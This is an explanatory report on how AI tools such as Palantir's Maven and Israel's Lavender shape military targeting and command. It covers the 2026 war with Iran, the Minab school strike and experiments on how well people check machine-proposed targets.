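# How advanced AI could change military command, targeting and force structure

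## What are command, targeting and force structure, and where does AI enter them?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, propose targets, compare plans and steer uncrewed vehicles, and these uses rely on quite different techniques. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, treats AI as a family of general-purpose technologies whose military effect depends on organisation, culture and doctrine as well as engineering. It therefore helps to know first how a force gives orders, how it chooses what to attack, and what it owns.

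Command and control (C2) is the authority, people and systems through which a commander directs forces. A staff interprets reports from the units and proposes plans, called courses of action. The commander chooses one and sends orders back to the units. In mission command, seniors set the aim and subordinates decide how to reach it, because subordinates on the scene can see things their seniors cannot, such as whether a bridge is still standing. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces the idea to the Prussian army reforms of the nineteenth century and notes that most Western militaries now aspire to it. NSCAI, a US commission on AI and national security, wanted it to remain the standard for the foreseeable future.

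Targeting is choosing what to attack, or to affect in some other way, and by what means. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary. This matters for AI because a warehouse becomes a target because of what it does for the enemy, but image-recognition software works from what it looks like. The joint targeting cycle is the repeated process of setting aims, choosing targets, matching weapons to them, striking and assessing the result. The kill chain is the shorter series of steps for a single target, from detecting it to striking it and checking the effect.

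Force structure is the number, type and organisation of the units and equipment an armed force keeps. It changes slowly, because ships and aircraft serve for decades and crews take years to train.

### One strike, step by step

A joint force commander, who leads land, sea and air units together, might have to stop an enemy division moving down a coast road. The commander begins by setting the purpose, which is to delay the division for a week, and the limits, which are to leave the port usable and refer any target near a hospital to a higher authority. American doctrine makes this the first of six phases of targeting. In the same phase, the commander also sets priorities, the criteria for identifying targets and the list of people who may approve targets. A language model can turn this guidance into tidy orders, and planning software can compare courses of action, but the commander still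 chooses the aim.

The staff then asks what the division cannot do without, and settles on fuel. The Joint Chiefs' manual also uses petroleum as its example of a target system. Analysts break the fuel supply into pipelines, depots and trucks, and break each depot into pumps and tanks. They can usually draw on databases of possible targets that US regional commands maintain in peacetime. Software helps them search old reports and combine information from several kinds of source into one picture, which is called fusion.

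The next step is detection. An image classifier scans satellite photographs and flags a warehouse outside a small town where tanker trucks keep stopping. Other software matches the photographs with radio traffic intercepted from the site. *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the research institute RAND for the US Department of the Air Force, examined this kind of merging as a way to find, fix and track targets.

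After a site is flagged on a map, analysts still need what NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) calls positive identification, and they must check the site against the no-strike list of protected places. Software can check the list instantly, but the result is only as accurate as the list. It can also gather evidence for and against the warehouse being a military depot. If the trucks belong to a dairy, though, more photographs of them will not help much unless somebody considers that explanation.

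Legal review runs alongside the targeting process. The staff judge advocate, the commander's military lawyer, advises on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when the force may shoot. Software can estimate collateral damage, the likely harm to civilians and their property, from the weapon's blast, the construction of nearby houses and the hour of the attack. Deciding whether that harm would be excessive for the military gain takes judgement, and allies do not agree on all the rules for making that decision. NATO's doctrine presumes that, in case of doubt, an object normally in civilian use is not contributing to military action. The United States formally reserved against that sentence, on the ground that customary law holds no such presumption. Anyone who builds a legal review tool for the whole alliance will have to choose whether to include the presumption.

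The staff works out which weapon would disable the pumps with the least damage to the town, who has it, and whether supplies allow its use. Computers are well suited to this kind of matching. The commander, or a delegate, then approves the attack and assigns a unit. Software can rank the options for that decision and forward the file. The assigned unit, here a missile battery, plans the missile's route and fires.

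After the strike, software can compare images taken before and after it and report that the roof is gone. Damage to the roof does not show whether the division has run out of fuel, which was the purpose of the strike, so analysts also watch the road. The cycle then starts again. In practice the phases overlap, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against treating them as a rigid sequence.

All of that was deliberate targeting, planned in advance. Suppose that the next morning a drone sees a dozen tanker trucks turn off the road into a wood. Because nobody had planned for them, they are a target of opportunity, and the staff turns to dynamic targeting, which normally deals with the current 24 hours. In the American sequence, the staff must find the trucks, fix them (establish what and where they are), track them, target them (choose a weapon and get permission), engage them and assess the result.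 NATO adds an "exploit" step before the assessment. The identification, legal advice and approval that took days for the depot now have to fit into minutes. The time that software saves is therefore most valuable when people have the least time to check its output.

RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from a British defence institute, lists AI-enabled tools for nearly every one of these steps, from data fusion and tracking to collateral damage estimates and post-strike assessment. It stresses that no single algorithm turns raw data into an approved target. The tools do separate jobs, and platforms such as Palantir's Maven Smart System bring them together on one screen.

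### Three kinds of military AI

The tools in the story fall into three groups, and much public argument runs them together.

Classifiers sort images or signals into categories. Engineers train one on many labelled examples (tank, bus, tanker truck), and it then scores each new image against each label. Users set a threshold score above which the system raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more real targets but also produces more false alarms. When targets are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct flags. Suppose a photograph shows 100,000 vehicles, of which 50 are the division's tankers, and the classifier catches 90% of the tankers while wrongly flagging 1% of everything else. It will flag 45 tankers and about 1,000 other vehicles, so roughly one flag in 23 is right. The flags can still help an analyst greatly, by leaving about a thousand vehicles to check instead of 100,000, but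 they would be a terrible basis for firing without checking. Enemies also adapt. *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, a 2021 study from the Australian Department of Defence that is old by the field's standards, described machine learning as excellent at finding hidden objects in clutter but easy to fool.

Language models and agents do the paperwork of a headquarters and, increasingly, some of its planning. A language model produces text in response to text, so it can summarise reports or draft an order. An agent is a language model or similar system with access to tools and permission to use them in sequence. It can query a database, run a simulation, read the result and try again. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) compare the language models of the previous two years to clever junior staff officers and say that agents will test courses of action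 in thousands of simulated battles overnight. They write for Scale AI, which sells such systems, so these are a vendor's promises, not results. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, claims that AI can cut the time a decision takes from days to minutes.

On-board autonomy is software that runs on the vehicle or weapon itself. In *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, a talk he gave after visiting Ukraine, Scharre (2024) reported that most drones there were still remotely piloted and so depended entirely on the radio link to the operator. When jamming breaks that link, software on the drone can hold a course, follow a target the pilot has already chosen or, in the most autonomous case, find a target by itself.

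A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks options while a person makes the decision. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, though governments disagree about the legal wording. The same classifier could be used in either. When it flags a target on an analyst's screen, people discuss the flag, but a drone's guidance computer may respond to the same flag by diving at the target. An accuracy figure alone is therefore of little use to a buyer, because the error rate might be identical in both systems while the consequences of an error differ.

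### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of sensing, deciding and attacking. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, a person can neither approve nor stop an attack.

In the example of the trucks in the wood, the drone in the first arrangement circles until an officer approves the strike. In the second, it announces its target and attacks unless the officer intervenes. In the third, it has lost its link, or never had one, and attacks any tanker truck it recognises inside a set area. Even then, people chose the area, the hour and the type of target and launched the drone, but they did so before anyone knew which trucks would be there.

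These labels describe what a person has the power to do, but not whether the person has the time or knowledge to do it. An officer with four seconds to stop a diving drone is on the loop in name only, and an officer who approves a hundred proposals an hour may be in the loop but add very little. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes the second problem worse. Official policy does not fit the labels neatly. RUSI notes that several Western militaries require "appropriate" or "context-dependent" human involvement, which relies on human judgement without requiring control over every action.

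The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" have also spread from weapons to staff work. Tadross and Jonker present the move from the first to the second as a key theme of their plan for agents in planning and command. A commander who supervises planning software is in a different position from one who supervises a weapon in flight, because there is usually time to reconsider a bad plan.

### Why speeding up one part is not enough

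Faster targeting uses up weapons faster. Suppose a staff can prepare 40 targets a day, each target needs one missile, and the force owns 2,000 missiles. The stock lasts 50 days. If software lets the same staff prepare 400 targets a day, the stock lasts five. Fox, a retired US Army officer, argues in *Obstructive Warfare* that faster kill chains lead to munitions shortages unless industry keeps pace. A commander short of munitions can attack less, choose targets more carefully or ask for cheaper weapons, and the last is a question of force structure.

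An attritable system is a platform cheap enough that its owner can accept losing it, and precise mass means large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons. A force built this way has many more things to direct. If every drone needs its own pilot, 10,000 drones in the air need 10,000 pilots and as many working radio links. Removing the pilots solves only part of the problem. A guest interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez pointed out that 10,000 drones each hunting alone are very different from 10,000 that cooperate. A person or a system still has to coordinate them so that forty don't attack the same truck. The commander of such a force sets areas, priorities and limits, and can hardly follow each machine.

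Command also depends on what the enemy can hit. Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* (2024) cites a US Army general who called Ukraine "the graveyard of command posts", because drones and precision weapons find large headquarters. The article also describes the opposite temptation, to use AI to run everything from one all-seeing centre. CSIS wants smaller staffs with AI support. The US Army War College's *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* includes a fictional scene in which troops in the field have these tools. Software alerts a Ukrainian that heat signatures in a ravine may mark an artillery staging point, and he requests a strike while headquarters is still working through the wider picture. The scene is not evidence that such software would be right, but it shows what a force would have to settle beforehand, such as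 who may request a strike based on such an alert and who is responsible if the alert is wrong.

AI is already used in military supply. According to RUSI, the US Defense Logistics Agency counts over 200 uses and 55 AI models at various stages of deployment. A model that predicts when an engine will fail can help a military keep more aircraft flying without buying new ones.

### If thinking were no longer scarce

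The tools described so far do part of a job. Advanced AI, in the military sense, means hypothetical future AI capable enough that human thinking no longer limits most military tasks. The idea overlaps with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ. The military idea assumes less, because it concerns only what limits military tasks.

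*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., RAND, January 2026) asks what happens to warfare once AI removes human brainpower as a bottleneck, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*. This method is useful because it assumes the intelligence is available and examines which obstacles remain, so nobody has to forecast which model will do what in which year.

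Even a flawless staff that never slept would be short of information when planning the depot strike. If the warehouse roof hides the pumps and no source has been inside, reasoning cannot reveal them with certainty. ScienceBlog reports this argument from the RAND study, along with a more technical one that combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the problem grows. The first argument is stronger, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases and computers routinely find good approximate answers to many NP-hard problems. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) adds that AI succeeded commercially where data was available, while war is full of fog and friction. Data can also mislead. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* describes an AI system that led analysts to believe a Chinese commercial ship was carrying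 nuclear components to Iran, after which the US military nearly boarded it.

Faster planning does not shorten a missile's flight time or increase the number of missiles in store. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour needs 33 minutes to cover 500 kilometres, during which a truck can drive a long way. An organisation also has to change its habits, training and budgets before it gets much benefit from AI. *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), by RAND researchers, argues that leading in AI is essential but insufficient without institutions that can turn breakthroughs into military capability before rivals do.

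These limits can change. According to the same article, AI-driven research is likely to reach electronic warfare and materials science. Better sensors would loosen the limits on information, and faster factories would loosen those on munitions. But these improvements take time and money, and a war may start before the factories are ready.

Burdette and his colleagues apply the supposition to four contests that they call "building blocks" of warfare. The first, quantity against quality, concerns whether to own many cheap systems or a few excellent ones. The second, hiding against finding, concerns whether targets such as fuel depots can be concealed from sensors such as satellites. The third, centralised against decentralised command and control, concerns how much headquarters should decide and how much it should leave to the units. The fourth, cyber offence against cyber defence, is fought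 over the networks, databases and software that the other three now depend on.

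## How does AI-assisted targeting work, and what has it done in war?

Burdette's four contests are set in a hypothetical future, but American staffs already do much of their targeting with the Maven Smart System, software that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. They used it in a war with Iran in 2026. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* notes that Maven is a decision-support system and that Pentagon policy still requires people to select the targets.

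### From drone video to a program of record

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than its analysts could watch. Some of that footage went unreviewed, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws partly on Palantir's unpublished documentation. The first software's only task was to find objects in the video. Google was an early partner but left in 2018, after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter against the work, and Palantir took over.

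The US first publicly tied Maven to particular strikes in February 2024, after its forces had hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, the chief technology officer of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that computer vision had helped to identify the targets. Later that year Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, the language model of the AI company Anthropic, onto classified networks.

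On 9 March 2026, during the second week of the war with Iran, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed that Maven become a program of record, meaning an approved purchase with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. The budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system for managing battles. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

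### What happens on the screen

Maven takes in satellite and drone images, radar, intercepted signals and written intelligence reports. Centcom's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, whose book on Maven is cited by CSIS. Defense One reports that Maven also uses social media and the military's own databases, including those of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Some of this data may be much older than the rest. An enemy missile launcher might appear in a picture taken that morning, while a nearby barracks comes from a database entry typed years ago.

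Computer-vision models then search the images. When a model recognises a launcher, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. The models make a lot of mistakes. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60%, against 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are at least two years old, and the models have probably improved. The figures also don't separate missed objects from false alarms.

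Fusion puts data from separate systems on one map. Manson described it to Democracy Now! as "Google Earth for war", with white dots that carry information such as elevation, coordinates and whether an object is friend or foe. Before Maven, analysts consulted several disconnected systems and sometimes carried printouts between them. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said that his people used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. He was speaking from memory and about his own project, but nobody seems to dispute that the old arrangement was slow. A fused map can still be wrong, and a ten-year-old error appears on it as the same kind of dot as a fresh sighting.

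The next step is nomination, which puts candidates on a list for attack. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how a user can ask for every radar station, missile battery or communications node and have the system rank them by importance. An algorithm then proposes and ranks aircraft or missiles that could hit the launcher by the farm, and the user compares time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result through a drone's camera. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving each detection by hand from one to the next. After the strike, the software can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

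Approval happens partly outside the software. Maven comes after the first intelligence inputs and before the reviews by lawyers and commanders, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. RUSI points out that it remains unclear how closely people supervised each function in the Iran campaign.

The language model is the newest layer and the one that accounts disagree about most. Palantir's documentation describes assistants that answer questions about uploaded documents, a studio where users build their own agents, and a tool that helps staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Centcom used Claude for "target identification" among other things. The Decoder credits Claude with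 suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One, relying on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, instead describes Claude as an interface that helps users work the other modules but does not itself recommend targets. It adds that Maven fused data and assessed damage before it had any language model.

That last point shows that Maven can run without Claude, but officers may still have asked Claude for a list. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense any specific examples from the war for its article *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, so there is little public evidence for the stronger claim about 1,000 suggestions. The Pentagon is replacing Claude after a contract dispute with Anthropic.

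### The figures from the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS and Bloomberg both report that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, though RUSI calls this a claim. For the whole air campaign, Stanley gave "13,000 targets in 38 days", or about 342 a day, and a White House accounting of 8 April gives the same total. Excluding the first day, the average is about 324, which fits the 300 to 500 a day that CSIS observed after three weeks, according to Pigman (2026), in *AI at war*.

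These counts come from the government that carried out the strikes, and they leave out a lot. The categories that Klare quotes from the White House (more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets) add up to about 5,000, less than two fifths of the total. A target is also not the same as a strike. Breaking Defense's article uses the two words interchangeably, but defence officials said the campaign used several munitions per target, according to Head Topics' *Trump, weighing new Iran strikes, faces a divided party*.

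It is unclear how much of this was due to Maven. CSIS writes that the first day's total was ten times what was possible before the system existed, but gives no earlier figure, year or source for the comparison. Taken literally, the claim means that American forces could once strike only about 100 targets in a day, but readers can't check whether that refers to 2003, 2017 or a planner's estimate. The same multiple appears later in the article, where an anonymous intelligence official credits computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a fivefold one, but that is the speed of preparing a target. How many targets a force can strike in a day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are ready and how much of the target list the staff drew up beforehand. Centcom had a database of possible Iranian targets long before February.

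Better evidence for speed comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation of a strike that went wrong. They told Bloomberg that preparing lists of proposed targets used to take hours, and that before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. This is still testimony rather than measurement, but it describes a particular task, and the officials were explaining a failure, so they had less reason to advertise the system's speed.

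The claim that 20 people did the work of 2,000 has a clearer origin. It comes from a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, about Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. The corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, using roughly 20 people where the older cell had more than 2,000 staff. Unlike the tenfold claim, this one has a real organisation as its baseline. But it compares an exercise with a war, and the corps had two decades of improvements in sensors and communications as well as Maven. The 20 also exclude the engineers who keep the software running and the analysts who fill the databases. CSIS doesn't say what "performance" covers. If it means targets processed per hour, the comparison doesn't show how many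 of them were the right ones.

Maven's use of language models can also be measured in tokens, the chunks of text (often parts of words) that a model reads and writes. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that daily use in Maven reached about 20 billion tokens at one point, and that peak daily use had risen by 4,425% from one month to the next. If 20 billion was the new peak, the old one was around 440 million. Breaking Defense estimates that a heavy user of a commercial chatbot uses 250,000 tokens a day, so 20 billion tokens equals the daily use of 80,000 such people. CSIS's estimate of the total number of Maven users is also 80,000. But token totals don't show how many people used the system or what they used it for. An agent that rereads a long file at every step uses tokens very quickly, whether the file is a target folder or a fuel ledger. Maven's overall usage grew far less,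 by 89% on classified networks and 38% on unclassified ones.

### The school in Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg investigated the strike and counted two Tomahawk cruise missiles. The evidence that they were American is strong. The research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks, as ProPublica reports. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, conceded on 19 May that the Pentagon's own inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. As of September, the US government had not publicly accepted responsibility.

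Counts of the dead differ. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* traces the figure of at least 175, which many early reports used, to Iran's ambassador to the United Nations. Iran has also said that the attack killed 168 children aged seven to 12. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted a journalist who objected that all the figures came from the Iranian government. A UN fact-finding mission has since made the most careful count, reporting in September that 157 people died, 123 of them children. Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156, including 120 schoolchildren. Both totals are well below the figures that circulated in the first weeks.

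The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and by 2018 satellite images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. But American intelligence still listed the building as a military facility. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The outdated entry went into Maven with the other candidate targets, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day.

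Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Centcom's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the Minab site, though the officials could not say whether a review would have caught the error.

Centcom opened a formal investigation in March under a general from outside the command. Officials say it has been nearly complete for months. In October, advisers to Hegseth were planning to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), citing The Atlantic, reported that the Pentagon had still not given the reasons for the strike. Without waiting for the Pentagon's report,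 the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

No public evidence shows that an AI model mistook the school for a military building, or that software chose it as a target without human review. People put the false label in a database and others failed to correct it, according to officials who spoke to reporters in March. The New York Times quoted officials as calling new technology an unlikely cause, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported much the same. RUSI also interprets the case as human error.

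Some evidence, though, suggests that reliance on AI helped the error go undetected. Officials directly involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Why they expected this is unclear. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to a person familiar with the matter, the company has added a function since the strike that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Maven previously lacked the function those personnel expected. All of this rests on unnamed sources, and the report that could confirm or refute it has not been published.

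The role of speed is harder to assess. Defense One infers that Maven let the staff produce targets faster than people could validate them. An essay carried by Palestina Komitee similarly charges that some people failed to update a database and others built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal. The officials say the order for a huge opening assault left less time to finalise targets. But the false entry had also gone uncorrected for most of a decade, when nobody was in a hurry. With more time, the staff might have looked at a recent photograph and seen the football pitch, or they might have trusted the database as their predecessors had. Several experiments have measured how well people check proposals of this kind.

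### Gospel and Lavender

Israel had used AI to propose targets in Gaza more than two years earlier. Most of what the public knows about it comes from intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to Yuval Abraham, a journalist at the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine. In November 2023 he described the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures to attack. In April 2024 he described Lavender, which rates how likely people are to be militants.

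Abraham's sources said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war. They said the army knew from a sample that about 10% of the markings were wrong, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that it belonged to a man. If that rate of error held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The sources also said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

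The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts must examine every target independently. But it has openly promoted the Gospel, which it described on its website in 2023 as a way to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that year that a machine had taken the army from 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. Unlike the American tenfold claim, his has a stated baseline, but both numbers come from him and neither measures accuracy.

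Later investigations supported parts of the account. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had followed the law. Human Rights Watch concluded in September 2024 that the army's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Neither investigation measured Lavender's error rate, so the 10% figure still depends on Abraham's sources.

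If those sources are right, Lavender failed for a different reason than Maven did at Minab. The American database had a false record about a building, and correcting that record would have fixed the problem. Lavender's scores were guesses about people based on patterns in their data, and a classifier of that kind will put some innocent people on the list even when every record it uses is accurate. Humans set the limit on civilian deaths without the software, so making Lavender more accurate would not have changed that limit.

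### Thirteen thousand targets and the aims of the war

Even if all 13,000 targets in Iran had been the right ones, it would still be unclear how far the strikes advanced US war aims. Joshi, quoted in Defense One, sees "operational excellence" in the campaign but no "causal mechanism" linking the targets to those aims. This complaint is older than AI, and Defense One cites an essay in which Kevin Baker says the race to produce targets faster than an enemy can respond goes back to Vietnam and Cold War nuclear planning.

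In Klare's account, American officers value Maven's speed because it lets them hit Iranian forces again before those forces can recover. This can work if the strikes outpace repairs. If Iran repaired 20 launchers a week and the United States destroyed 30, for example, the number of working launchers would fall. But it would keep falling only while the strikes continued, and by November stocks of critical munitions were a leading worry at the Pentagon. The approach also works only when the aim is to destroy things. If the aim is to persuade a government to give up a nuclear programme for good, the number of launchers destroyed is poor evidence of progress.

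The Pentagon has nonetheless reported on the war largely in target numbers. RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Claims Trump 'Kicked Their Teeth In' With 'Historic Military Victory'* (2026) reports that on 10 November Hegseth declared a "historic military victory" and listed the 13,000 targets first as evidence, ahead of Iran's sunken navy and grounded air force. A day later President Trump said that he wanted "a total victory, not a 93 percent victory", and he was soon considering new strikes to stop Iran from rebuilding its nuclear and missile programmes. Meanwhile, senior Pentagon officials were debating what a resumed war could realistically achieve, a question that the American targeting cycle places in its first phase, before anyone draws up a list of targets.

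## Can people check the targets that a machine proposes?

The United States counted 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone had to check a target, since staff can review a planned list well before the strikes begin. Hours of work are a more useful measure. Suppose a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each target, finding a recent photograph, tracing the database entry to its source and recording a decision. A thousand targets would then take 333 hours, or about 42 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. At the average rate for the whole campaign, 14 or 15 people would be enough.

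Forty-two reviewers are not many for a force with tens of thousands of Maven users, but Centcom's civilian-harm team had shrunk to one person, who would have had 29 seconds per target in an eight-hour shift. Checking also takes more people when one reviewer per target isn't enough. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* argues that commanders using the Gospel would probably want several human sources to cross-check a target, which would cancel at least some of the efficiency gain.

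Lists of people can be far longer. Checking each of the 37,000 names that Israel's Lavender system reportedly marked for 20 minutes would take more than 1,500 eight-hour shifts. At the reported 20 seconds each, it would take about 26. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) doubt the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

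### Rare targets and false flags

Reviewers have the most mistakes to catch when targets are rare, as the tanker trucks were among 100,000 vehicles. In an invented example, a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 1%, or 10,000, are fighters. A classifier catches 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, so it flags 9,500 fighters and 9,900 civilians. Just under half of the people it flags are fighters. Its maker could still truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate, because it classifies about 990,000 of the million adults correctly.

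Reviewers then check the 19,400 flags. Suppose they wrongly reject 5% of the real fighters. The accuracy of the remaining list depends on how many of the civilians they notice.

| | Fighters on the list | Civilians on the list | Share of the list that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| Reviewers catch 80% of false flags | 9,025 | 1,980 | 82% |
| Reviewers catch 20% of false flags | 9,025 | 7,920 | 53% |

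A second team that was as careful as the first and worked from separate evidence would cut the number of civilians on the list from 1,980 to 396. If it read the same file as the first team, it would tend to miss the same civilians and might leave nearly all of them on the list.

The number of civilians flagged also depends on who is scanned. If other intelligence first narrowed the million down to 50,000 people, 10,000 of them fighters, the same classifier would flag 9,500 fighters and only 400 civilians. In practice, its error rate would probably rise, because many of those civilians would be relatives and neighbours of fighters, and their data would resemble the fighters' data.

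### Two kinds of mistake in air defence

American Patriot missile batteries twice shot down friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March a Patriot's computer classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Patriot's crew fired and killed both airmen. On 2 April a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

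The crew that hit the Tornado could have refused the shot, but it had about a minute to decide. A British board of inquiry found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The battery also lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the air traffic, so the crew had little information beyond what the system showed. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited.

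Base rates were also a problem for the Patriot. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq fired only a handful of ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot defended. With so many friendly aircraft passing so many radars, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually.

The opposite mistake killed far more people in 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and relied on its own wrong judgement. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Training crews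 only to distrust computers would make another such mistake more likely.

### What the experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, and for the opposite tendency to reject it. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by three features of the wings and tail, then had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among the best informed. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered the quiz questions about AI correctly,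 so the best-informed group may have included few real experts.

In May 2025 Kahn and her colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They report that the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, against 9.0% for the civilians. Both figures are low partly because they include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, according to the study's statistical model. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested.

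The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is hard to trust. The researchers say they selected cases where the advice contradicted a person's first answer. But 236 cadets each classified five of the easier aircraft, and an AI gave the advice about four times in nine, which makes roughly 524 trials before any selection. The paper's total is 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had no reason to change the answer. This problem doesn't affect the finding that cadets showed less automation bias, but that finding can't show that their training was the cause, because West Point also selects its students.

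The largest experiment with military personnel, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested 2,015 Israeli personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the opposite of the excessive trust in machines that people usually fear. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially when the collateral damage would be high. More detailed information closed the gap. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

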